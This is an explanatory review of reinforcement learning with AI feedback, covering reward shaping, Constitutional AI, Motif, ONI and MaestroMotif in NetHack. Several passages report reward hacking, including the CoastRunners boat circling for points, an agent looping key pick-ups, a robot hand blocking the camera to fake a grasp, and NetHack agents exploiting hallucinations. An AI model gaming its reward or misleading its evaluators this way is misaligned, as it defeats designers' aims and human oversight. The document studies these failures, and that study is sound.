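# AI Feedback for Specifying Rewards and Skills in Reinforcement Learning: Methods, Failures and Checks

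## Background: rewards, skills and human feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. For most of the field's history, a person decided what earned the reward, either by writing a formula or by judging the agent's behaviour. Since about 2022, researchers have given more and more of this work to language models, the text-trained neural networks behind chatbots, and to vision-language models, which also take in images. Researchers call a model's judgements of behaviour AI feedback when they use them as a training signal.

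### Learning from reward

Researchers use many puzzles in which an agent in a small grid of rooms has to complete a task, such as picking up a key, opening a locked door and walking to a goal square on the other side. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one collection, BabyAI, with instructions such as "go to the blue ball, then pick up the grey key", and rates it easy for a simple learning algorithm.

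At every step the agent is in some state (where it stands, whether it holds the key, whether the door is open) and takes an action: move, turn, pick up, drop, open. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses. After each action the reward function returns a number, and training tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of these numbers with later ones counting for less:

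return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent that reaches the goal thirty steps from now has a return of 0.99³⁰, about 0.74. An agent that takes sixty steps has a return of about 0.55, so training favours the shorter route.

A reward that arrives this rarely is called sparse, and it is hard to learn from. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and until it reaches the goal by chance, every episode returns zero, which gives the algorithm no basis for favouring one behaviour over another. If exactly one sequence of ten actions worked, with six actions to choose from at each step, random play would find it about once in 60 million attempts. A real grid offers many routes, which improves the odds, but they still fall steeply with each further step the task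 requires. After a first success, the algorithm still faces the credit assignment problem, which is to work out which of the thirty actions earned the reward. The record of the episode doesn't show that picking up the key mattered more than a pointless turn to the left.

The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds intermediate rewards, such as 0.1 for picking up the key. But the agent can also drop the key and pick it up again. If nothing ends the episode, doing this every two steps forever gives a discounted return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 5, counted from the first pick-up. Picking up the key once and walking to the goal gives less than 1.1, so a good learning algorithm will learn to keep dropping the key and picking it up.

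### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The designer in this example wanted an agent that gets through the door, but the agent maximised a proxy reward, a number that stands in for that aim. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r* for what the designer wants and r̃ for the proxy, and call the reward misspecified whenever r̃ fails to preserve the order in which r* ranks behaviours. Because only the order matters, a reward of 100 for the goal instead of 1 would do no harm, but the small bonus for the key makes looping score higher than finishing.

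A misspecified reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent gains high proxy reward without achieving what the designer wants. It does not always do so, because a weak learner may never discover how to exploit the flaw. Some researchers also use a stricter definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy reduces performance on the true objective. Applying this definition requires a ground truth, meaning an independent measure of that performance.

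The best-known case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a collection of such stories. Researchers trained an agent on the game's own score, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored about 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the race. Researchers could not have found the fault from the scoring formula alone, because it depended on where the targets were and on their reappearing.

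NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, poses the same difficulty on a far larger scale and has become a standard test for reward design. The program generates more than 50 new levels for every game, and death is permanent. To win, which players call ascending, the player must descend through the levels, fetch the Amulet of Yendor, escape with it and offer it to a god. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a research environment with 93 actions and a set of smaller tasks, such as finding the stairs down or reaching a character called the Oracle. The game also prints short messages about what has just happened, which a language model can judge.

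Ascension, which means winning NetHack, is easy to detect but so rare that an agent rewarded only for it learns nothing, so researchers usually train agents on the in-game score. Küttler and colleagues considered the score a sensible proxy but warned that experts can win with a very low one. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

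Language-model agents that play NetHack directly have improved quickly. In July, *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a best single run of 25.7% on a scale that uses human games to estimate how likely a player who got that far is to win. In September, GPT-6 Astra won outright on its third attempt (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes the wins by bots and models so far as narrow ones, achieved with beginner-friendly characters. These agents already know a good deal about the game before they play. An agent that starts with no such knowledge and learns by reward faces the long-standing obstacles listed in *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark of games for language models, which are sparse reward, difficult credit assignment, very long games and a lot of chance.

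### Two meanings of "skill"

Giving an agent units of behaviour larger than single actions can make a long task manageable. Researchers call these units skills, but they use the word in two quite different senses.

In reinforcement learning, a skill (technically called an option) is a trained sub-policy with a condition for when it may start and another for when it stops. For example, "fetch the key" might start in any state where the agent has no key and stop once it holds one. If "open the door" and "walk to the goal" are also options, a task that would take thirty decisions takes three, and random exploration has a fair chance of finding the right order. Someone must still specify what each option should achieve, usually with a separate reward.

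For an agent built on a language model, a skill is written text that the agent consults, such as "if a door is locked, look for a key of the same colour before trying other rooms". The agent or a person can add a skill without training a network, by saving the text in a skill library and retrieving it when it seems relevant to the task. Some written skills are programs. Voyager, a Minecraft agent described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), builds a library of reusable code snippets as it plays, and *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) studies code-based skills in NetHack. A person can inspect and correct a written skill by reading and editing it, but a sub-policy is a set of network weights that a person can only watch in action and retrain.

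### When people did the judging

Until recently, most reinforcement learning studies took the reward function as given and concentrated on the training algorithm, according to *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a review of work combining reinforcement learning with large language models. In simulated robotics, the reward function was typically a short formula over distances, positions and velocities, which an engineer had written for that one task. Many tasks are hard to specify this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors and it is not clear how to write that function.

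They had people recognise good behaviour instead of defining it. While the agent practised, the system picked pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and showed them to a contractor who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. The contractor marked one clip as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these preference labels. The agent trained on the reward model's output, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience.

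In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent trained on real human feedback never got past the first level. A more telling result came from a simulated one-legged robot, which learned to do backflips without a reward formula, from 900 comparisons gathered in under an hour.

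Labelling required little human work by the standards of the time. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the largest jobs cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. But each new task needs its own labels, and they cannot all be collected in advance. When the researchers collected every comparison at the start of training, they did not cover behaviour the agent developed later. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

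People also make mistakes that an agent can exploit. In a related experiment, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and human judges saw it from a single camera. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Skill Preferences*, extended the method from single actions to skills, arguing that longer tasks would otherwise need an impractical number of labels. They used a simulated robot arm in a kitchen and a data set that deliberately mixed expert demonstrations and random movements in equal parts. Labels on 120 recordings trained a classifier to tell the two apart, and the system then extracted skills, each a run of ten actions, mainly from the recordings that the classifier scored highly. A further 300 to 1,000 labels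 per task trained the robot to combine the skills, for instance to open the microwave and then move the kettle. The system matched one that had clean demonstrations and the true reward on five of six tasks, but it solved none of the six when skills were extracted without feedback.

However, all of those labels came from a program that stood in for the human teacher and preferred whichever clip had brought the kitchen closer to its finished state. The counts therefore apply to a teacher who never makes mistakes. In the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, real people were in some cases only half as efficient as such a program, which would double the number of labels needed.

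Training a chatbot on human preferences typically takes tens of thousands of labels. Better tools for human judges help to a limited extent. In an expert evaluation for *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an interface for comparing whole groups of behaviours elicited 86.7% more preferences than the usual pairwise comparisons.

### Language models take over

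In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic went much further, using about ten written principles in place of the many thousands of human labels for harmlessness. They began with an assistant that was helpful but would also help with harmful requests. They had it answer such requests, criticise its answers in the light of a principle and rewrite them, and then trained a model on the rewritten answers. That model produced pairs of answers, and a language model chose the better of each pair according to a principle. The researchers then trained the reward model on these choices.

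Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than earlier ones trained on human labels. A change in instructions may explain part of the difference. Anthropic asked these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while those who had labelled data for the older assistant had tended to reward evasion. People also still wrote the principles and many of the harmful requests, and they provided every label for helpfulness.

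A few months later, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to agents that act in games and negotiations in *Reward Design with Language Models*. They used the language model GPT-3 itself as the reward function, without a separate reward model. Their prompt had four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective, a text account of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether this met the objective. A small program converted the answer to a 1 or a 0, and the agent trained on that reward.

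One test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The agent had to accept or refuse as a particular user would, for example one who turns down anything below 30%. GPT-3 was not told the user's rule, but it labelled new proposals accurately after seeing a single example with a short explanation. Without the explanation, its labelling accuracy dropped by 31.67% on average, and the accuracy of the trained agents dropped by 28.8%. The agents were about as good as the labels, but the game lasts only one step, which leaves an agent little room to do anything except follow them.

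The reward is still a proxy for human values when an AI model replaces the human judge. According to Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking, the agent then optimises against one model's approximation of those values, and the reward has the same blind spots as that model.

Comparing and scoring behaviour are the simplest jobs to give a language model, since evaluating behaviour is often easier than producing it. *Motif*, from the Montreal AI institute Mila, builds on this observation by having a language model compare NetHack messages. A model can also write the reward function as program code, an approach that *ROOT* (2026) continues. It can also write the skills themselves, either as descriptions for an agent to train on or as instructions for the agent to read.

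The designer still does some of the work of specifying the reward, though less than before. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, the designer stated the objective, picked the examples and wrote the programs that turned the agent's behaviour into text and GPT-3's answer into a number, thereby deciding what information GPT-3 received. For a set of simple two-player games, the researchers also adjusted the wording of the prompt on one game until GPT-3's answers were accurate, then kept the prompt's structure for the others. This adjustment requires knowing the right answers. The method is meant to approximate the user's true reward function, which, as they acknowledge, is not available in practice.

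## Turning a model's comparisons into a reward

Kwon and colleagues had GPT-3 judge every episode, which is practical in a game that lasts one step. An agent learning NetHack may practise for two billion steps, far too many for a language model to judge. Martin Klissarov, Pierluca D'Oro and colleagues at Mila and Meta therefore had a language model judge a sample of situations in advance, and trained a small, fast reward model to reproduce its judgements. Their method, Motif (2023), follows the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, except that a language model replaces the contractors and judges lines of text instead of video clips.

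### From game messages to preference labels

Motif starts from a collection of observations, each showing what a player would see on screen at one moment, with no record of actions or rewards. NetHack prints a message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", on about 10 to 20% of screens, and the language model judges an observation by this message alone. The researchers gathered about ten million observations by saving games from an existing learning agent at regular intervals during its training, so the collection included both clumsy and competent play. They then drew 500,000 random pairs from these observations.

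They gave the two messages of each pair to the largest chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. In the prompt, they asked the model to summarise NetHack and the game's goal, then analyse the two messages, and finally choose the first, the second or neither. One sentence of the prompt told it to prefer agents that maximise the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". A short program extracted the choice from each answer. If it found none, it prompted the model once more, and it discarded the pair if the second answer had no choice either. About 90% of answers contained a usable choice.

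In one published example, Llama 2 compared "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." with "It's solid stone." It chose the first, explaining that a staircase offers a way deeper into the dungeon and a helmet helps in combat. The choice is sensible, but the explanation is partly wrong because this staircase leads up. The label records only the choice, so a faulty explanation does no harm if the choice is right, but the data doesn't show when it has led to a wrong one. When Llama 2 compared "It's solid stone." with an empty message, it answered "neither".

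### The Bradley–Terry model

The labels are comparisons, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each observation. The reward model r is a small neural network that turns a message into such a number, and training adjusts the network until its numbers predict the labels. To connect the two, Motif uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

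P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose that A is "You find a hidden passage." with a reward of 1.2, and B is "It's a wall." with a reward of 0.2. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) shows that only the difference of 1.0 matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.0) ≈ 0.73

Training then minimises a loss, which is large when the label is one that the reward model considered unlikely:

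- label "A": loss = −ln P(A preferred to B) = −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31
- label "B": loss = −ln P(B preferred to A) = −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31
- label "neither": loss = the average of the two, ≈ 0.81

An "A" label widens the gap between the two rewards, while a "B" label narrows it and eventually reverses their order. At this point the slope of the loss is 0.73 for "B" and 0.27 for "A", so a label that contradicts the current rewards moves them nearly three times as far as one that agrees. A "neither" label draws the rewards together until they are equal, where its loss reaches a minimum of 0.69.

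Over many labels these pushes balance. If Llama 2 chose A over B in three comparisons out of four, the loss would be lowest at a probability of 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, between their rewards. If it chose A every time, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so the gap would be limited only by the network and the length of training. The size of a gap therefore mainly reflects how consistently the model chose one event over the other, and is a poor measure of how much better that event is. For example, a model that always prefers three gold pieces to two produces a large gap between them, even though they differ by only one piece.

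### The threshold and the episode count

The formula also leaves the zero point open, since adding 5 to every reward changes no preference. The Mila team therefore rescaled the outputs to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and then made two further changes:

reward = r(message) / N³ if r(message) is at least the median, otherwise 0

Here N is the number of times that exact message has appeared in the current episode.

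The threshold guards against labelling noise. Without it, small and possibly accidental differences between dull messages would steer the agent. But the threshold also discards real information. The messages with the lowest rewards include "You collapse under your load." and two about kicking a pet, and after the cut these earn zero, like every other message below the median.

Dividing by N³ discourages repetition. The second time a message appears, its reward is an eighth of the first, the third time a twenty-seventh, and even endless repetition adds up to only about 1.2 times the first reward. An agent that keeps dropping a key and picking it up again therefore gains almost nothing by repeating itself. When the team removed the division, training failed because of similar repetition. Llama 2's labels favoured weapons and armour, and the agent kept seeking them in endless loops, although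 the available actions gave it no way to use them.

The agent then trains in the game with a standard algorithm, using either this reward alone or a weighted sum of it and the game's own reward. The reward model stays fixed during training.

### Why judging can be easier than acting

Judging a NetHack message is easier for a language model than playing the game. The judgment requires only the knowledge that hidden passages are good for explorers. Playing requires reading a map made of text symbols, choosing among dozens of commands and predicting what each will do, thousands of times in a row. The policy learns these skills by practice. The Mila team also used a language model directly as the player, with little work on the prompt, and it made no progress.

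Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, tested the explanation on web-page tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm. They let GPT-4o choose actions directly, with worked examples and rounds of self-criticism, and compared it with agents trained on AI feedback from smaller open models. GPT-4o did as well as these agents only on the web tasks. When the researchers asked a model to predict the next observation, it was right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. A judge doesn't need this ability, because it sees what happened. The explanation is incomplete, though, and the researchers thought that something else must also contribute to the failure in Wordle.

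Newer models have had the same trouble with fine control. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* compares 14 models that played NetHack one command at a time, and they averaged 0.69% on a scale of progress derived from human games. GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 3% of games this way, but in 84% when it could call ready-made code for jobs such as exploring and fighting. GPT-6 Astra has now won the game, so the reason to use a model as a judge rather than a player is more about cost than it was in 2023. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, a game played one command at a time cost $4.35 on average, whereas Motif's policy network ran at about 20,000 steps per second on one graphics processor and a few dozen processor cores at most.

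A language model can rank "The door opens." above "It's a wall." from general knowledge, but some comparisons need a calculation, which the model can get wrong. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) tested several Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on comparing two paths through a grid by how often each visited a goal square. The models did poorly, mainly because they miscounted. GPT-4.1, which wrote a few lines of Python to do the counting, labelled all 100 test pairs correctly.

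### How well the agents played

Agents trained only on Motif's reward finished with a higher NetHack score than agents trained on the score, and agents trained on both did even better. Established exploration methods, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, brought no significant improvement on this task. The Mila team also ran a control in which every message earned a reward of 1, so the agent was rewarded for seeing varied messages regardless of their meaning. This control was not competitive with Motif, which suggests that the content of the labels mattered.

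The game score did influence the experiment indirectly, because the observations came from agents learning to maximise it and the prompt named three ways to increase it. Without the sentence of guidance, agents trained on Llama 2's labels still played well, but clearly less well than with it.

Agents trained on the score hurried down the stairs and met monsters they were too weak to fight. Those trained on AI feedback survived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. Agents trained on both rewards used these combat skills to go deeper, but did not survive as long. Players start the game with a pet, and killing it raises the score. Score-trained agents killed the pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on AI feedback, although the second figure varied widely between training runs.

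The team attributes much of the gain to labels that favor events likely to lead to later progress. "The door opens." is among the most highly rewarded messages, even though opening a door achieves nothing in itself. Because the reward model gives a reward as soon as a door opens, the learning algorithm doesn't have to discover that doors lead to new rooms, and new rooms to stairs and gold.

This helps most when the task's own reward is sparse. In two tasks, the agent earned a reward only on entering the third or fourth dungeon level. Agents trained on that reward alone never succeeded, while agents trained on AI feedback made substantial progress. Agents trained on both did better still. On an easier task, reaching the second level, Motif learned faster than an exploration bonus but ended with a lower success rate. The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives below the fifth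 level. Agents trained on both rewards succeeded in about 30% of games, the first real progress on this task without human demonstrations. However, they mostly did so by exploiting hallucinations in the game instead of travelling to the Oracle (see the later section on errors in the reward).

Of the three sizes of Llama 2 that the team compared (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), the larger ones produced agents that reached the third level more often, and the largest produced agents that found the Oracle far more consistently. The largest also needs the most computation, which Mila estimates at 72 hours of GPU time per 100,000 pairs, compared with 32 for the smallest. The advantage of size may have been specific to that generation of models. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, reran Motif with Llama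 3.1 and found no significant difference between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions on either the score or the Oracle task.

A designer can steer the agent by changing the sentence of guidance. The Mila team wrote three versions and compared each resulting agent with one trained on labels from the unguided prompt:

| Guidance in the prompt | Change in the matching behaviour | 95% interval |
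|---|---|---|
| Maximise gold | +106% gold collected | 64% to 157% |
| Engage in combat | +150% monsters killed | 140% to 161% |
| Go down the dungeon | +17% descents | 9% to 26% |

The reward for combat closely followed the wording of its description. Because the description specified fighting and made no exception for pets, the reward raised the value of "Really attack the little dog?", a question the game displays before the player strikes a pet. MaestroMotif, a later system, trains a separate skill from each such description.

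### Labelling while the agent learns

Motif can only score kinds of situations that are already in its data set. To test how much this matters, the Mila team removed parts of the data. Performance hardly changed when they kept only the middle half of the range of game scores, or dropped every game above 700 points, which left about 100,000 pairs. It collapsed when they kept only a few tens of thousands of pairs from a still narrower range. Each cut reduced both the amount and the variety of data, so the test doesn't show which reduction caused the collapse.

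Zheng and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Motif, objected to where its data came from. Collecting Motif's observations took a billion steps of play by agents that were learning from the game's score. A designer who already has a reward that gives such frequent feedback has less need of a language model. Their system, ONI, needs no data set collected in advance. While the agent practises, a separate machine running the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 labels messages from the agent's own games, and the reward changes as labels arrive. The language model is much slower than the game, so ONI sends it the newest messages first and continues training without waiting for the labels. Over two billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, the language model labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the observations.

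Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning a language model's labels into rewards. In the simplest, the model labels messages as helpful or unhelpful, a table stores the labels, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever a helpful message appears again. The second trains a classifier on the same labels, so that it can also reward messages the model has not yet labelled. The third uses comparisons between pairs of messages, as Motif does. The classifier matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it still did well. The table came close, probably because messages repeat so often early in the game. With only 1% of the labels, the table fell far behind, but the classifier did not.

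Comparing pairs brought no significant gain over the classifier, although it can express degrees of value that a yes-or-no label cannot. It was also more fragile. The agent failed to learn when the researchers removed duplicate messages before drawing pairs. They suspect the cause was the blank message, which the agent sees constantly. As one of some 70,000 entries, it hardly ever reached the language model, so the reward model had little data for scoring the most common observation in the game.

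It is unclear how much the language model contributes on these tasks, because a simpler baseline closely tracked Motif and ONI when it used the same division by episode counts. The baseline adds up standard word vectors (lists of numbers that encode each word's typical usage) for the message and for a description of the goal, then rewards the agent according to how similar the two sums are. Without the division, its success rate was zero on all three tasks where the researchers tested it. Much of the benefit in early NetHack may therefore come from roughly identifying which words matter and penalizing repetition.

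The language model proved useful when the goal became harder to express. Zheng and colleagues trained some agents to collect gold without killing monsters and others to kill monsters without collecting gold. Word similarity produced nearly identical agents because both descriptions mention gold and monsters. With labels from Llama 3.1, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on combat.

Fresh labels become more important when the designer can't count repetitions, as with camera images that never recur exactly. In NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues replaced the division by counts with an instruction to the model to avoid repetitive sequences, and showed it pairs of short sequences instead of single messages. This worked about as well as counting if the model labelled new behaviour during training. Performance collapsed when the labels were collected beforehand or when the reward depended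 only on the current observation.

When comparisons are labelled during training, the reward model keeps changing, so algorithms that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly can end up using outdated rewards. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), which applies language-model comparisons to stretches of traffic control, recalculates every stored reward whenever the reward model changes. An untrained agent also produces little worth comparing. *PRIMT* (2025) describes early robot trajectories as uniformly poor and incoherent, which makes preferences between them ambiguous. It therefore fills the initial data with varied trajectories that a language model has generated for the task.

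### AI feedback and other kinds of reward

Klissarov and colleagues also compared four ways to get a reward from a model: preferences between observations, direct scores from 0 to 5, program code, and the similarity between an observation and a description of the goal. Only preferences gave useful rewards in all four of their settings. Direct scores did nearly as well as preferences on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack, and similarity did worst overall. Comparison isn't the only workable format, since ONI's yes-or-no labels succeeded in NetHack, though ONI's prompt contained four worked examples showing the model what to count as helpful.

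AI feedback averaged 89.93, compared with 86.3 for rewards designed by people. The researchers considered the two roughly equal, since an expert could always write more knowledge into a reward. On one robot-arm task, sweeping an object into a hole, agents trained on the feedback model's original judgements succeeded only 15% of the time. The researchers then trained the model further on images of the task with captions by GPT-4o, and the 89.93 average includes the result after this training. About 100 captioned images were enough for a large improvement.

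One experiment tested such a reward in a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal. The reward model picked out the moments when the agent took the key and opened the door, so no one had to decide how much reward to give for taking the key. The agent learned in a fraction of the steps it needed when it was rewarded only for reaching the goal.

### What the feedback model has to know

All these text-based versions need captions that mention the important events. NetHack supplies them, but in most other settings someone has to write a captioning program or use a model that compares images. The feedback model also needs knowledge of the domain. Before choosing Llama 2, the Mila team asked an older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, about NetHack, and its answer described the game as a first-person shooter. Missing knowledge is sometimes easy to supply. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the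 colour code in Wordle, the model's preferences became nearly useless, but adding hints about the new rules to the prompt fixed them.

A missing goal is harder to make up for. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) ran Motif on the BabyAI grid puzzles but hid each puzzle's instruction from the feedback model. The reward model then predicted held-out labels with 50.2% accuracy, no better than chance. It was also trained on only 5,000 pairs, far fewer than Motif used in NetHack. But the missing goal was probably the main cause, since 78.8% of the feedback model's answers referred to a task that the prompt had never stated. In one pair, the situations were identical, but the agent did nothing in one and tried to pick up the object in front of it in the other. The feedback model's answer treated the task as going somewhere and favored doing nothing, which would be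 the wrong label if the task was to pick something up. Llama 2 could do without guidance in NetHack because every game has the same well-known aim.

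## Training skills from written descriptions

Motif produces one agent trained on one reward. A designer who wants different behaviour has to change the prompt, collect new labels and train again, which takes several days of GPU time. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) uses Motif to train five reusable NetHack skills, each from a description of one or two sentences. For each new task, a language model writes a short program that calls these skills, and the agent needs no further training.

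### The parts of an option

The skills are options, meaning sub-policies with start and stop conditions. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option formally as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- π, the policy, gives the probability of each action in each state.
- β, the termination condition, gives the probability of stopping in each state.

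After each action, the agent uses β to decide whether to end the current option or continue it. When the option ends, a second rule, the policy over options, picks the next one from those that can start in the current state. A single action also counts as an option that always ends after one step.

An option's start and stop conditions make learning easier because the policy only has to work where the option can run. For instance, a robot's policy for docking with its charger can ignore all states where the charger is out of sight. Sutton and colleagues also let an option's decisions depend on everything that has happened since it started, so that it can time out after a set number of steps.

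MaestroMotif uses a simpler version in which I and β each return yes or no. The policy over options chooses a new skill only when the current one stops, which saves computation. But *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of this branch of reinforcement learning, points out that the less often an agent reconsiders, the longer it may persist with a poor choice. A badly written stop condition can therefore spoil a well-trained skill.

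### Five descriptions, five rewards

The researchers acted as designers and chose the skills themselves:

| Skill | What its description asks for |
|---|---|
| Discoverer | Fight monsters and find gold and scrolls, without dropping them or leaving the level |
| Descender | Go down the dungeon urgently, and avoid staying on a level or going up |
| Ascender | Go up a level, "no matter the consequences" |
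| Merchant | Negotiate with shopkeepers and sell to them, without stealing |
| Worshipper | Use altars to find out whether items are cursed or blessed, rather than to pray |

To every description they added an instruction to refuse, above everything else, to anger the character's god.

In the first of four phases, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters compared pairs of observations separately for each skill, and the team trained five reward models on its choices using Motif's method. Motif's feedback model had received only the game's messages, but early experiments showed that these gave too little context for rewards specific to each skill. Feedback for the Descender, for example, depends on whether the agent has just reached a deeper level, and a message such as "You kill the newt!" doesn't show that.

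The team therefore added some of the player's statistics, such as dungeon level and experience level, and showed how the observation had changed over the previous 100 steps. If the dungeon level rose from 2 to 3 in one observation and stayed at 2 in the other, it is easy to judge which one the Descender would prefer. The change also helps clarify statistics that are ambiguous on their own. For example, a "hungry" character may have been full a while ago, or may have been fainting from hunger and since eaten.

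Without the statistics, performance across the tasks fell to roughly 30% of its full level, and it fell by a similar amount when the feedback model was given the statistics but not how they had changed. The team also needed recordings of human games, which cover more kinds of situations than the agents' own play. The rest of the data came from earlier agents, which were trained to maximise the game score, according to the project's code repository. Zheng and colleagues objected that Motif relied on data from agents that already had a useful reward, and that objection therefore applies here too.

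The reward differs from Motif's in two ways. The threshold is much higher, so only observations in the top 15% of a skill's reward distribution are rewarded, or the top 5% for the Discoverer. The penalty for repetition covers only the last 20 steps instead of the whole game. This shorter window makes the method usable where counting over a whole episode is impractical, but an event that recurs every 25 steps receives its full reward each time.

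### Start and stop conditions as code

A reward model can't determine when a skill should run, so in the second phase a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the start and stop conditions as Python functions. The team could also have learned these conditions from preferences, but *Discovering Temporal Structure* suggests that code may be simpler and take fewer resources.

Only the Merchant and the Worshipper have start conditions, and the other three skills may start anywhere. NetHack draws its world in coloured text characters, and the start function receives the characters around the player, their colours and the number of items the player carries. To write this function, the model had to recall which character and colour represent a shopkeeper or an altar.

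The stop function receives the name of the running skill, how long it has run, the current and previous depth, and the results of the two start conditions. The designers told the model to stop any running skill when the agent could start the Merchant or the Worshipper. For the Descender, a change of depth is an obvious signal to stop. Deciding when to stop the Discoverer is harder because it is meant to explore the whole level and none of the inputs records how much the agent has seen, so the code can only use indirect signs such as elapsed time.

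The agent's health is also missing from these inputs, so the stop function cannot interrupt a MaestroMotif skill in response to a loss of health, though the skill itself may learn to react to danger. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, a skill returns control to the language model when something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health, and the model can then choose a different skill.

### Training the skills together

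In the third phase, the same large model wrote the rule that chooses between skills during training. The designers asked for a player that explores each of the first few levels, descends to a maximum depth and then climbs back up, stopping at shops and altars along the way. In the fourth phase, the agent played under this rule and learned all five skills by reinforcement learning. While a skill was active, the agent trained only on that skill's reward. The repository's training command runs for four billion steps.

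One neural network controls all five skills and takes an extra input that indicates which skill is active. When the researchers gave each skill its own output layers instead, performance collapsed. They suspect that the skills' updates interfered with each other because the Discoverer ran almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper.

Training the skills together in the same games was just as important. When the team trained each skill in separate games, most of them failed to maximise even their own rewards. A Merchant that starts alone at the top of the dungeon has to explore and survive until it finds a shop, but its reward depends on what happens once it gets there. In joint training, the Merchant starts only after the Discoverer and the Descender have taken the agent to the shop. The simple skills improved first, which let the agent reach situations where it could practise the harder ones.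 The team calls this an emergent curriculum because nobody had to set the order of training.

The Descender, for example, starts as a random policy. The training rule calls it whenever the Discoverer finishes a level on the way down. The Descender's reward model gives higher rewards to observations in which the agent has moved deeper, so the policy learns to look for stairs and take them. The stop function then returns control to the rule, which calls the Discoverer on the new level.

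Joint training of this kind doesn't reward a skill for leaving the agent in good condition for the next one. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added this incentive in Craftax, a survival game partly inspired by NetHack, by crediting each skill with later skills' rewards as well as its own. A skill for collecting iron, for instance, learns not to rush towards the ore if that would leave the agent badly hurt next to a monster.

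### From a request to a program

Once the skills exist, a user describes a task and the large model writes a new policy over skills, again in Python. The most instructive example is a task called Discovery Hunger. The agent has to reach the Oracle's level, known as Delphi, but only after finding a side branch called the Gnomish Mines, getting hungry and eating there. The entrance to the Mines is a second staircase somewhere on levels 2 to 4. The published program works roughly as follows:

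1. On the level with two staircases down, it calls the Descender. If the agent arrives in the main dungeon instead of the Mines, it calls the Ascender and tries again.
2. In the Mines, it calls the Discoverer to explore and find food.
3. It brings the agent back to the main dungeon and calls the Descender until level 9, the deepest at which Delphi can be.

The Descender never learned to tell the two staircases apart and doesn't need to, because the program checks where the agent has arrived and corrects a wrong choice. With a single reward function, the agent would have to learn this whole sequence by trial and error.

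The designer still did some of the planning, though not the programming. In the request, the designer explained how the two branches connect, told the model that the Discoverer would find food in the Mines, and advised heading straight for the Oracle afterwards. The model could also use two existing routines for moving between the branches.

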